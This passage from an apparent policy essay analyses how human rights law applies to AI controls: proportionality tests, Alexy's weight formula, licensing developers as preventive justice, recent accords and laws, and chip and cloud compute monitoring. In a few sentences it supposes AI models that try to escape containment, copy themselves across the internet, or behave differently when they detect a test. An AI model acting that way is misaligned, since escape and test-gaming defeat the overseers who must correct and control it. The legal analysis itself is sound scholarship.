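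Both systems affected huge numbers of innocent people, so numbers alone don't explain why they were treated differently. Britain could have fixed its system by adding safeguards, but Russia's decryption rule would have made everyone less secure even with safeguards. Putting a hidden access point for inspectors in every AI chip would raise the same objection, while requiring owners to report how many chips they have would not.

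The two rulings are compatible, even though only the German court requires a specific danger. The Strasbourg court sets a minimum standard for 46 countries, so national courts are free to be stricter. It also leaves those countries considerable discretion over national security, and its ruling dealt mainly with international communications.

### A law to inspect every large computing job

Suppose a European state passes a law requiring cloud providers to open and inspect every job that uses more than 1,000 advanced chips for over a day, and to report any "dangerous AI training" to a security agency. The providers would do the inspecting, but the state would be responsible for the interference because its law compels them.

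Most of the customers would be companies. The Covenant protects only individuals. The Strasbourg court has extended article 8 to companies, but gives them less protection than individuals. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), for example, it allowed tax inspectors to copy a server that several companies shared. Individuals might have a stronger complaint. If a hospital trains a model on brain scans, inspecting the training job could reveal patients' medical data.

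The law would partly fail the clarity requirement. Anyone can count chips and hours, but a developer couldn't tell in advance what qualifies as "dangerous", and the agency could stretch the word to cover anything it disliked. Parliament could fix this by specifying an amount of computation, or types of training data such as virus genomes.

Public safety is a legitimate aim. The law is probably also suitable, since catching some dangerous training would help even if other developers used their own data centres. Its necessity would be hard to show, because providers could first report each job's size and the customer's identity, then inspect the contents of only those jobs that gave reason for concern.

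Whether the law is proportionate depends on whose computing job the provider inspects. A company training a model more capable than any before it is creating the risk, which gives the state a much better reason to inspect it than the German police had to investigate a Muslim student. States routinely inspect nuclear plants and chemical factories without suspecting the owners of wrongdoing. A weather service running a forecast has no such connection to the risk, even if it uses as many chips.

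The law would clearly fail on safeguards, because no independent body approves the search criteria, nothing limits how long the agency keeps the data, and customers have no way to complain. A better version would use a clear threshold, have an independent body approve the criteria for opening a job, require prompt deletion and let customers challenge a report. That version would have a good chance of being upheld by the European Court of Human Rights.

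### Alexy's scale

The final weighing can seem like guesswork. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003), in *Balancing and Subsumption*, contrasts it with subsumption, which means applying a rule to a case that falls under it, and gives balancing a structure of its own. His weight formula can be written as:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line is for the right and the bottom line is for the aim. I₁ is how severely the measure interferes with the right, and I₂ is how badly the aim would suffer without the measure. Each scores 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. A is the abstract importance of the right or aim. R is the reliability of the evidence, which scores 1 if reliable, ½ if plausible and ¼ if not evidently false. The right prevails if W is above 1, the aim prevails if W is below 1, and the legislature may choose if W is exactly 1.

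For example, a health warning on cigarette packets interferes lightly with a tobacco company's business, while the harm from smoking is serious and well established. If business freedom and health are equally important in the abstract, W is ¼, so the warning is justified.

The table applies the formula to opening every large computing job. It treats the interference as moderate and certain, the catastrophe as serious, and the two abstract weights as equal.

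| Evidence that the law would help avert a catastrophe | Right | Aim | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2 | 4 | ½ | The law is justified |
| Plausible | 2 | 2 | 1 | The legislature may choose |
| Not evidently false | 2 | 1 | 2 | The right prevails |

Alexy's scale stops at 4, so beyond that point a larger catastrophe doesn't strengthen the case for the law. In an expected-value calculation, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing ten quadrillion future lives counts as ten million deaths. That figure rises with the number of possible future people, so a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh any right. On Alexy's scale, the worst imaginable harm, backed by the weakest admissible evidence, scores 1, which is too low to justify any moderate interference that is certain to happen.

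Bostrom's surveillance tag is a serious interference with privacy, so it scores 4. Even reliable evidence of an approaching catastrophe would only produce a tie. That seems too strict, since life arguably has more abstract weight than privacy. If it has twice the weight, the tag is justified when the evidence is reliable, the legislature may choose whether to require it when the evidence is plausible, and the right to privacy prevails when the evidence is weak.

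The cap gives the murder of one person and the death of eight billion the same score of 4, which is hard to accept. The discount never falls below ¼ for a danger that isn't evidently false, so even a far-fetched catastrophe ties with a light interference. Alexy has also suggested a nine-step scale that runs from 1 to 256. With the same discounts, the worst harm on weak evidence then scores 64 and outweighs an interference in the middle of the scale, which scores 16. A bounded scale therefore prevents tiny chances from outweighing every right, but how many rights it protects depends on its upper limit.

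The spacing is also open to question. Thomas Riehm objects that Alexy's way of forming the scale is not transparent. "Light", "moderate" and "serious" give an order, but they don't show that serious is exactly twice as bad as moderate. In the middle row of the table, the right would prevail if the three levels were scored 1, 2 and 3, but the aim would prevail if they were scored 1, 3 and 9. The formula helps show what a judge has to argue about, but it can't settle a close case.

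### The charge that balancing dissolves rights

Some critics reject the weighing altogether. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that rights lose their special force once judges treat them as values to be balanced against other values. Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional lawyer, called proportionality an assault on human rights. Critics of this kind doubt that balancing is a rational method at all, and Borowski presents Alexy's formula as part of the reply in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*.

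The test includes much more than balancing, which answers the critics better than its orderliness does, since cost-benefit analysis is orderly too. The state has to justify any limit on a right, and a vague law or an unnecessary measure fails before anyone weighs its benefits. The Siracusa experts also held that no limit may jeopardise the essence of a right, and the German court requires harm to be sufficiently probable even when it would be enormous. The test is therefore stricter than Posner's balancing and more flexible than an absolute constraint. In practice, it often resembles threshold deontology, with judges deciding where the threshold lies.

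### Duties to protect life

Defenders of strong AI controls can appeal to human rights law too. Both treaties require the law to protect everyone's life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in General Comment 36 (2018) that this duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private people and companies. States must take reasonable measures against such threats, as long as the measures don't impose a disproportionate burden.

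The Strasbourg court set out a similar duty in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The court held that the police must act if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. It found that the police had not breached this duty, and added that they must respect people's rights to liberty and privacy while preventing crime.

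*Osman* fits catastrophic AI risk poorly, because everyone is a potential victim and the danger may not be immediate. Cases on industrial accidents fit better. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned of the danger. The court held that states must regulate dangerous activities, including through licensing and supervision.

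Climate change offers an even closer comparison. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about global warming. The court found that Switzerland had violated article 8 by failing to put adequate climate rules in place. It gave states little discretion over whether to act, but a lot over how to do so. A government that ignored catastrophic AI risk entirely might therefore lose a similar case. But the judges could rely on broad scientific agreement about the climate, whereas estimates of the risk from AI range from near zero to about 50%.

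The Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may fulfil its duties to protect only by constitutional means, because otherwise the ban on disproportionate intrusions would be meaningless. Haas thought this undervalued security, and that without security the promise of freedom "rings hollow". Even if she is right, a state that must prevent a disaster can usually choose among several ways of doing so, and its duty to protect rarely requires the most intrusive one.

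### An emergency that lasts for decades

In a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state whose measure fails the ordinary test may still suspend (or "derogate from") some of its obligations under both treaties, including those on privacy and expression. It may do so only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it must tell the other parties what it is doing and why. Under the Covenant, it may not suspend freedom of thought.

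The Siracusa Principles interpret these conditions strictly. The danger must be actual or imminent, and a mere "apprehension of potential danger" does not justify a measure. The state must also show that the ordinary limits on rights would be inadequate. By this standard, the general possibility of an AI catastrophe isn't an emergency, but there would be one if evidence showed that a powerful system had escaped its developer's control and was copying itself across the internet.

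A serious risk that persists for decades is a harder case. The Human Rights Committee holds that derogations must be temporary, but the Strasbourg court has been more flexible. *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) concerned the same detention policy that the House of Lords had condemned in 2004. The court noted that the emergency in Northern Ireland had lasted for many years, and held that a state need not wait for a disaster before acting. It accepted that there was an emergency but still found the detentions disproportionate, for much the same reason as the House of Lords.

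The European Court of Human Rights could therefore accept a long-lasting AI emergency, but the government would need to show that the danger was real and imminent. A government that accepted Christiano's estimate of about 10% over the next year could make a respectable case, while one that accepted the expert panel's 0.3% by 2030 would find it much harder. Judges could also reasonably doubt that a government believed its own claim of imminent danger if it started reading everyone's messages but let developers go on training ever more capable models.

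States have little reason to use derogation for a risk that lasts for decades. Derogation is meant for situations that leave no time for ordinary lawmaking, and a parliament with decades to prepare can pass a law with safeguards and review it every few years.

### Human rights bodies on controls over AI

Human rights bodies have mostly discussed AI as a threat to rights and have said less about whether controls on AI threaten rights. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously endanger human rights until adequate safeguards exist. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI requires its parties to consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban. Neither supports the idea that restricting AI is inherently suspect, but both mainly concern the use of AI rather than research or training.

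The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, deals more directly with the controls in its 2025 *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*. It accepts that national security is often a legitimate reason for controlling AI hardware, but warns governments not to treat the race for AI as a "blank check". Export controls can deprive people of computing power in countries that have nothing to do with the security concern. Tracking chips to prevent smuggling could also compromise privacy and security if it made users' devices trackable or more vulnerable to attack.

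The Global Network Initiative is more favourable to making developers assess the risks of their models. It thinks such assessments usually serve a legitimate purpose, and that their absence can harm privacy and lead to discrimination. But it notes that in China, risk assessments meant to uphold "core socialist values" may force developers to censor speech that human rights law protects.

Hardware controls are hard to test against the usual standard for restricting speech. In General Comment 34, the Human Rights Committee requires a state to show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat. A government can show this for a speech that is about to start a riot, but a shipment of chips is several steps removed from any expression it might enable and from any catastrophe. The Global Network Initiative recommends particularly careful proportionality analysis for such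 indirect effects. But its brief concentrates on privacy, expression and non-discrimination, so a government would still have to decide how much weight to give the lives that the controls might save.

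## Licensing developers before they have done wrong

Under a licensing law, an AI company that had never harmed anyone would need official permission before training or releasing its next model. The objection is that the state would be restraining the company for what it might do. Lawyers use the term "preventive justice" for the principles that govern coercing people to prevent future harm rather than to punish past wrongs.

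Traffic law uses several kinds of control. A court punishes a drunk driver for doing wrong. Someone who carelessly reverses into a neighbour's fence has usually committed no crime, but is liable for the damage. A ban on street racing applies to everyone, however skilled. Licensing differs from these because it forbids everyone to drive until an examiner has passed them, so even a perfectly safe driver who skips the test breaks the law.

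Liability restricts developers least, since a company can do as it likes provided it pays for any harm. But at $10 million a life, a disaster that killed ten million people would cause $100 trillion in damage. A company worth $1 trillion could pay only 1% of that, and no payment would help the dead. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the company too little reason to prevent the disaster. The threat of punishment also doesn't deter a developer who believes a system is safe.

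A ban would take effect in time, but it would also stop developers who could have worked safely. A licence lets those developers go ahead, but an official must decide who they are, whereas a ban at least treats everyone alike.

### Coercion without a crime

The criminal lawyers Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner ran a project on preventive justice at Oxford from 2010 to 2013, because scholars had written a great deal about when the state may punish people but much less about when it may coerce them in advance. They accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm. But the University of Oxford's *Preventive Justice Project* page warns that measures taken for security can undermine an older kind of security, that of the individual against the state. It therefore resists the stronger view of the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought preventive justice "preferable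 in all respects to punishing justice".

*Preventive Justice* (2014) argues that the state has a duty of justice as well as a duty to protect. Under the duty of justice, the state must treat people as responsible agents and respect their rights. It should coerce them only as a last resort and on accurate grounds, and should use no more coercion than is necessary and proportionate to the harm. It should also provide procedural safeguards and regular review.

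Ashworth and Zedner worry particularly about procedure. In *Interview with Professors Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner*, they told Tzannetaki and Billis about some 25 kinds of preventive order in English law. One kind lets the police ask a court to keep a man away from playgrounds because he may be a danger to children. The court uses civil procedure, but breaking the order is a crime, in many cases punishable by up to five years in prison. He can go to prison for walking past a playground, although nobody has proved at a criminal trial that he was dangerous. An AI licence could work the same way, with an agency setting the conditions and a criminal court enforcing them.

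Beyleveld and Brownsword, in *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling, smart prediction*, ask whether the values that limit punishment also apply to prevention. One reason for doubt is that a convicted person either committed the crime or didn't, whereas nobody can check whether someone the police stopped would have gone on to offend. Beyleveld and Brownsword reply that courts have no direct access to the truth about past crimes either, so punishment and prevention both have to rely on evidence.

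A second reason for doubt is that prevention manages risk without blaming anyone. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), when it upheld the pretrial detention of dangerous defendants as "regulatory". Justice Marshall objected that Congress could then impose a night-time curfew on the unemployed, if it found that they committed much of the violent crime, and call that regulation too. Beyleveld and Brownsword side with Marshall, arguing that the state makes an adverse moral judgment about someone when it restricts him as a likely criminal. They conclude that the state should have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he would otherwise have committed a serious crime, even if the restriction covers a whole class of people.

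No licensing scheme could meet that standard, because nobody can show beyond reasonable doubt that every untrained pilot would crash, and crashing isn't usually a crime. But Beyleveld and Brownsword were writing about crime prevention, and they accept that the state passes no moral judgment on an innocent person who carries a dangerous disease. A company applying for a licence is more like the carrier than a criminal suspect, because everyone who wants to do the same thing has to apply. Their other requirements suit licensing much better. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the person restricted must be able to demand reasons and challenge them.

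Carvalho (2015), in *Review of Preventive justice*, argues that Ashworth and Zedner mostly extend the principles of punishment to prevention. As a result, he says, they don't adequately explain why prevention seems legitimate in a liberal state, sometimes as a way to protect liberty. This criticism has some force here, because the case for licensing rests on protecting other people's lives and freedom.

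Ferzan (2014) argues in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence* that someone who acts on an intention to cause harm, or on a willingness to take unjustifiable risks with other people, loses any moral complaint about being stopped. A company would probably meet this condition if its own tests found that a model kept trying to escape and it went on training the model without better containment. But licensing also restrains companies that merely want to start training, and wanting to train does not meet the condition. Licensing is therefore what Ferzan calls "pure prevention", and its defenders have to argue that burdening the developer is fairer than leaving everyone else exposed.

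### Poisons and epileptic drivers

John Stuart Mill accepted in *On Liberty* (1859) that governments may take precautions against crime before anyone commits it. But he thought this power "far more liable to be abused" than the power to punish, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. For example, the freedom to buy kitchen knives makes it easier to stab someone.

Mill's example was the sale of poisons. If people used poison only for murder, the state could rightly ban it, but they also use it for innocent and useful purposes. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, which would make poison expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. The register would make it much harder for a murderer to escape detection,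 with little trouble for honest buyers.

Mill's register deters murder by making murderers easier to catch. This is a good reason to prefer registration to licensing for most uses of AI, but registration, like any threat of punishment, is of limited use when the harm is accidental or beyond repair. Mill held that conduct leaves "the province of liberty" when it carries a definite risk of damage to others. Test results showing that a model can guide novices through making a virus would be evidence of a definite risk. A forecast alone is weaker evidence, especially since informed people disagree widely about AI.

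In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick discussed a man with epilepsy who wants to drive. The man might drive for years without hitting anyone, but other people may reasonably want him off the road. Nozick thought they could forbid him to drive if they compensated him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis, because he would be giving up a common and important part of ordinary life for their safety. He thought they would owe nothing to someone they stopped from playing Russian roulette with other people's heads.

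Nozick also explained why people can't impose risks on others and just pay for the damage later. Some injuries can't be compensated, and people would live in fear of them even if they knew they would be paid. But he admitted that he saw no principled way for a theory of natural rights to determine how much risk is too much.

Mill regarded trade as a social act, so a company that plans to spend $5 billion training a model more capable than any before it can't claim that selling the model is a private matter. If the company were refused a license, Nozick's rule would pay it little or nothing, because training such a model isn't part of ordinary life and the rule compensates for disadvantages, not for profits the company had hoped to make.

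A lone researcher who rents eight chips for a weekend to study why small models make arithmetic mistakes has a much better case. Her experiment poses no definite risk to anyone, so on Mill's view the state should leave her alone, or at most ask the supplier to record her name. If a licensing law covered her and the application cost $50,000, it would shut her out of her profession for the sake of other people's safety. Nozick's rule would require those people to compensate her. The simplest remedy is to exempt her or pay for her application out of public funds.

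### Gates at training, release and paid access

Mark and Scher call their licensing model "approval regulation", and they mainly examine what American courts would allow. They consider the policy "sound", though they say they aren't specifically endorsing it as a priority. Scher also helped write Barnett and colleagues' proposals for halting AI development, so Mark and Scher's favourable view of such rules is not surprising.

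Under this scheme, a developer would make a safety case before development begins. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the planned model won't cause unacceptable harm. Training could start only once the agency approved. After training, the developer would need permission to sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers use the model while the weights stay on the company's servers. It would also need permission to publish the weights. A sensible agency would be stricter about publishing weights, because a company can switch off an API if a problem emerges.

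Mark and Scher borrow from three existing regulatory systems. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design, then separately approves the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory work through human trials to review, and continues to monitor it after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires permission to build a reactor, a licence to operate it, and features that prevent accidents. For AI, comparable features could include keeping the computers off outside networks and stopping anyone, or the model itself, from copying the weights out.

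They also suggest that mandatory standards could begin as early as "model ideation", when a developer is still working out what to build. The aviation comparison fails here, because an engineer may sketch any aircraft she likes. A law that applied to AI developers at that stage would come close to licensing thought. A check just before a large training run would catch the same dangerous models without restricting how developers explore ideas.

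### Hearings and the power of the agency

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law. Mark and Scher argue that there is no fundamental right to technological innovation, so courts would uphold a licensing law against a challenge based on such a right if the law had any rational connection to a legitimate aim. They go too far in calling due process concerns "negligible" in their summary, because their analysis finds that a developer may have a right to fair procedure. Free speech raises separate questions, because a licence can restrain publication.

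How much procedure the Constitution requires depends on how important the developer's interest is, how likely the agency is to make a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would burden the government. Georgia used to suspend the licence of any uninsured driver who had an accident and didn't post security for the damage, without considering whether the driver was at fault. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that the state had to hold a hearing on fault before taking the licence away. An AI company could similarly demand a hearing before it lost a licence, unless the danger was imminent. In 1908, the Court ruled that a city could seize rotten food before hearing the owner's objections.

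A company can claim this protection only if it is already entitled to what it would lose. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a lecturer whose one-year contract had run out had no right to a hearing about its renewal. Mark and Scher therefore suggest licences that expire unless the developer renews them, so that no developer is entitled to one indefinitely. This is good legal advice for a regulator, but it raises a concern about fairness. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has as much at stake on the day its licence expires as it had the day before. A fair law would guarantee it reasons and an appeal whether the government revokes its licence or refuses to renew it.

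Spending of that kind might also give a developer a constitutional claim to compensation if the government stopped a release. Mark and Scher mention this possibility but do not pursue it. If courts accepted the claim, American law would be more generous to the company than Nozick's theory is.

No US agency has the power to license AI models. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of major economic or political importance, and in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to allow licensing. The Defense Production Act lets the president secure supplies for national defence, but they think it is a poor basis for keeping a model off the market.

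A new agency would also be slow. For an important rule, White House officials can take up to 90 days to review the draft. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 if the rule is complex, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take up to 360 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. The agency would need separate approval to ask companies a standard set of questions, and getting it takes 208 days of preparatory steps and up to 60 days of review.

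Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from these procedures because models change faster than the procedures allow. They are right about the speed, but public comment also lets a university laboratory point out that a badly drafted rule would catch its harmless work. Zedner, in *Terrorism, the ticking bomb, and criminal justice values*, warns that the supposed imminence and scale of a threat can lead people to consider measures they would otherwise find indefensible. Congress could instead let urgent rules take effect immediately but expire after, say, nine months unless the agency has put them through the normal procedure.

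### Objections to licensing

Critics say that licensing reverses the burden of proof. People may normally do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and the state has to prove that they broke it, but a licence applicant has to prove that she should be allowed to act. Defenders can reply that the presumption of innocence protects people from being condemned for something they didn't do, and that refusing a licence doesn't condemn anyone. The developer also knows far more about its model than the agency does, so it makes sense for the developer to produce the evidence.

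This reply justifies making the developer run the tests and hand over the results, but not letting an official refuse without explanation. Mark and Scher recommend requiring the government to justify any denial, at least if courts treat models as speech. That would divide the burden sensibly, with the applicant supplying the evidence and the agency, if it refuses, explaining why that evidence isn't good enough.

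A law that demanded proof of safety could amount to a ban, because there may be no evidence good enough to satisfy it. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a model causes disaster less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure. Even those would prove little if the model behaved differently when it detected a test, or if real users did things that the testers hadn't thought of.

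Some defenders would accept that result. They would say that nobody should build a machine unless someone can show it won't kill everyone. That is a serious argument for a ban, but they should make it openly so that legislators can judge the ban on its merits. A licensing law could instead require what a developer can demonstrate, such as secure weights, working shutdown controls, and test results below a stated level on tasks like designing a virus. It would certify precautions rather than safety, and some dangerous models would still be approved.

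Licensing could also favour large companies over start-ups. If an application cost $20 million, it would take 0.2% of a company's $10 billion budget but 20% of a start-up's $100 million budget. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An AI agency would have to hire many of its experts from the companies it licensed. Courts would offer a rejected start-up little help. Mark and Scher think a claim of unequal treatment would fail unless the agency had singled out one developer for no rational reason.

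Congress could reduce the problem by setting fees in proportion to revenue, requiring licensing officials to publish their criteria and the reasons for each decision, barring those officials from moving straight into jobs at companies they had licensed, and exempting small developers. None of this would remove the advantage of having a large legal department. But large companies train the most capable models, so a law aimed at those models would restrain large companies first.

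Any cut-off will catch some harmless projects. If it depends on the size of the training run, it will cover a large model that only predicts protein shapes for new medicines, and miss a small one that designs toxins. Defenders can answer that developers above the cut-off only have to apply. The strength of that answer depends on whether the agency clears obviously harmless projects, such as the protein model, within a week or takes a year. As with inspections of computing jobs, developers could first submit a short notification, then a full application only if the notification raised concerns.

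Finally, defenders point out that states license pilots and drug makers without any outcry about rights. This shows that hardly anyone believes in an absolute right to take up a dangerous activity without permission. But some licences may still be unfair, and drug licensing has always had critics, because patients die while waiting for medicines that turn out to work.

The comparison also depends on how well regulators understand the danger. Aviation officials can study thousands of crashes, and drug regulators can compare patients who took a pill with patients who didn't. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Nuclear power is the better precedent, because the United States began licensing civilian reactors in the 1950s, before any of them had a serious accident. But physicists already understood how a reactor could fail, and they agreed far more about this than AI researchers do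 about loss of control. The precedent therefore supports licensing more strongly for dangers that tests can reveal, such as a model's ability to help someone make biological weapons, than for dangers known only from argument.

### Amodei's proposal, the White House accord and binding law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for the leading AI companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

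A power to block training can be less restrictive than a licence. If a developer may go ahead unless the government objects, officials can't hold it up by failing to act, and the government has to justify stopping it. The waiting period is less selective, because it would delay careful and careless developers equally, but it leaves officials no room for favouritism. It would also give an agency little time. Under the ordinary procedure, the first White House review of a new rule could take all 90 days, so the agency would need to have its rules ready before the model arrived.

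David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic could afford to comply and some of its rivals could not. But the charge is about Amodei's motives and who would benefit, and a self-interested proposal can still be a good one. The effect on competition would depend on details such as which companies had to wait. If Anthropic were four months ahead of a rival and only the leader had to wait 90 days, its lead would shrink to about one month. If every company had to wait 90 days on reaching the same level, its lead would stay at four months.

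The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models are to monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent auditor checks them again, and a board committee oversees everyone involved. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to write these measures into law. For now the accord creates no new legal duties. Trump described it as morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

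The companies agreed to the accord, so it raises almost none of the objections that licensing does. A government that wanted to license developers would have to explain why this milder arrangement wasn't enough. It could point out that the auditors report to the company's own board, that no outsider can stop a release, and that a developer who didn't sign has promised nothing. Still, if the companies published the results, a year or two of audits would give legislators much better evidence about which controls work.

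Binding law goes further than the accord in some places, but it mostly requires developers to assess and disclose risks. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

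None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model. The European Commission has the closest thing to a licensing power, because it can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk. But it can do so only after finding the problem, which is too late if the weights are already public.

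## Monitoring chips and cloud computing

A government can't stop a dangerous training run that it doesn't know about. Most proposals for detecting such runs start with the chips, because a large data centre is much harder to hide than code or data.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that developers achieve 30% of that in practice. At that rate, a developer would need about 43,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. At Sastry and colleagues' cloud price of $5.60 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $520 million.

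Such chips are also rare. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 they made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a government could monitor them without monitoring phones and laptops. They compare the chips to uranium, which states have tracked for decades. The chips are easier to track than uranium in that one company controls some steps in making them, but harder to detect at a port because they aren't radioactive.

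Monitoring chips is much less useful against small or existing models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's open model Llama 2 with one chip and $200.

### From serial numbers to source code

The table lists the main ways of monitoring compute. The last row covers proofs about a computation, which are an alternative to inspecting it. Some of the ratings come from Barnett and colleagues, who graded the technology in 2025. "High" means no technological hurdles remain, and "low" means not even a working prototype exists.

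| Method | Data collected | Who sees it | What it can reveal | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Serial numbers, sales, owners, sites | Registry officials | How much compute an organisation has | High in 2025 for tracking shipments |
| Location check | Timing of a chip's replies | The chip maker or an export agency | Roughly where the chip is | Low in 2025, but demonstrated by May 2026 |
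| Know-your-customer rule | Names, owners, payment details | The cloud provider, and the state if it requires reports | Who is behind an account | Routine in banking |
| Workload classification | Chip-hours, power use, network traffic | The cloud provider, perhaps a regulator | Whether a customer is probably training a model, and when | High in 2025 for measurements from outside the chips |
| Inspection of code or data | Code, training data, model weights | The cloud provider or an inspector | Trade secrets and personal records | Possible now |
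| Proof about a computation | A signed or mathematical statement | A regulator | Whether one claim is true | Low in 2025 |

### Finding the chips

A registry shows who bought a chip, but the buyer can move it afterwards. Inspectors can visit and count the chips, or a server can check their location remotely. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves very little, because an ordinary network delay could have caused it. The check also fails if a smuggler extracts the key and uses it to answer from somewhere else.

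For chips in a data centre, this is hardly an invasion of anyone's privacy. The same check on a laptop would track its owner.

Developers have demonstrated location checks of this kind on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports such requirements, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

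The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is a bill to stop people smuggling chips to China. A House committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips and let it choose among methods such as audits and location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so a smuggler who knew when the inspectors were coming could move the chips first. In June, Representative Huizenga (2026) proposed an amendment that would begin with a study of possible mechanisms.

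The Senate's annual defence bill was expected to include the Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office, but lawmakers were still negotiating in mid-November. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for the defence package on December 3.

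### Knowing the customer

A developer can also rent chips, and the registry then shows only who owns the data centre. A know-your-customer rule requires cloud providers to identify their customers before serving them, as banks already do.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed making American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or exercised substantial control over it (National Law Review). They would have had to tell the government if they knew that a foreign customer's work could produce a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks (Gibson Dunn, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*). The rule had not been enacted by March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).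 Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

Sastry and colleagues argue that checking only the direct buyers of very large amounts of compute would impose almost no privacy burden on consumers. That seems right. A company spending $500 million on chips can't reasonably expect to stay anonymous. But they note that a fixed threshold could come to cover much of the industry as it grows. Identity checks are also fairly easy to evade, because a developer can set up several companies and rent a modest number of chips through each.

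### Guessing what the chips are doing

A cloud provider can often guess what a customer is doing without reading any code. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips running near full power for weeks and exchanging data at regular intervals, while demand for a public chatbot rises and falls with the time of day. Providers already collect some of this information to bill customers and keep the machines running.

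Guesses about whether a workload is AI training, based on chip activity, are least reliable in the most important cases. A climate simulation can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, just as training can. Reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the work on leading models, makes training look more like serving customers because the model spends most of its time producing answers for a grader. A developer with something to hide could also add meaningless work to disguise the pattern.

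Usage patterns reveal little about individuals, but a competitor could use them to infer when a company's next model will be ready. The sensible use for these patterns is to decide which computing jobs warrant a closer look.

### Opening the job

Inspectors can determine what a large computing job is doing by reading its code and data, but they may also see personal records. Requiring every large job to be opened to inspectors would probably fail the necessity test in human rights law.

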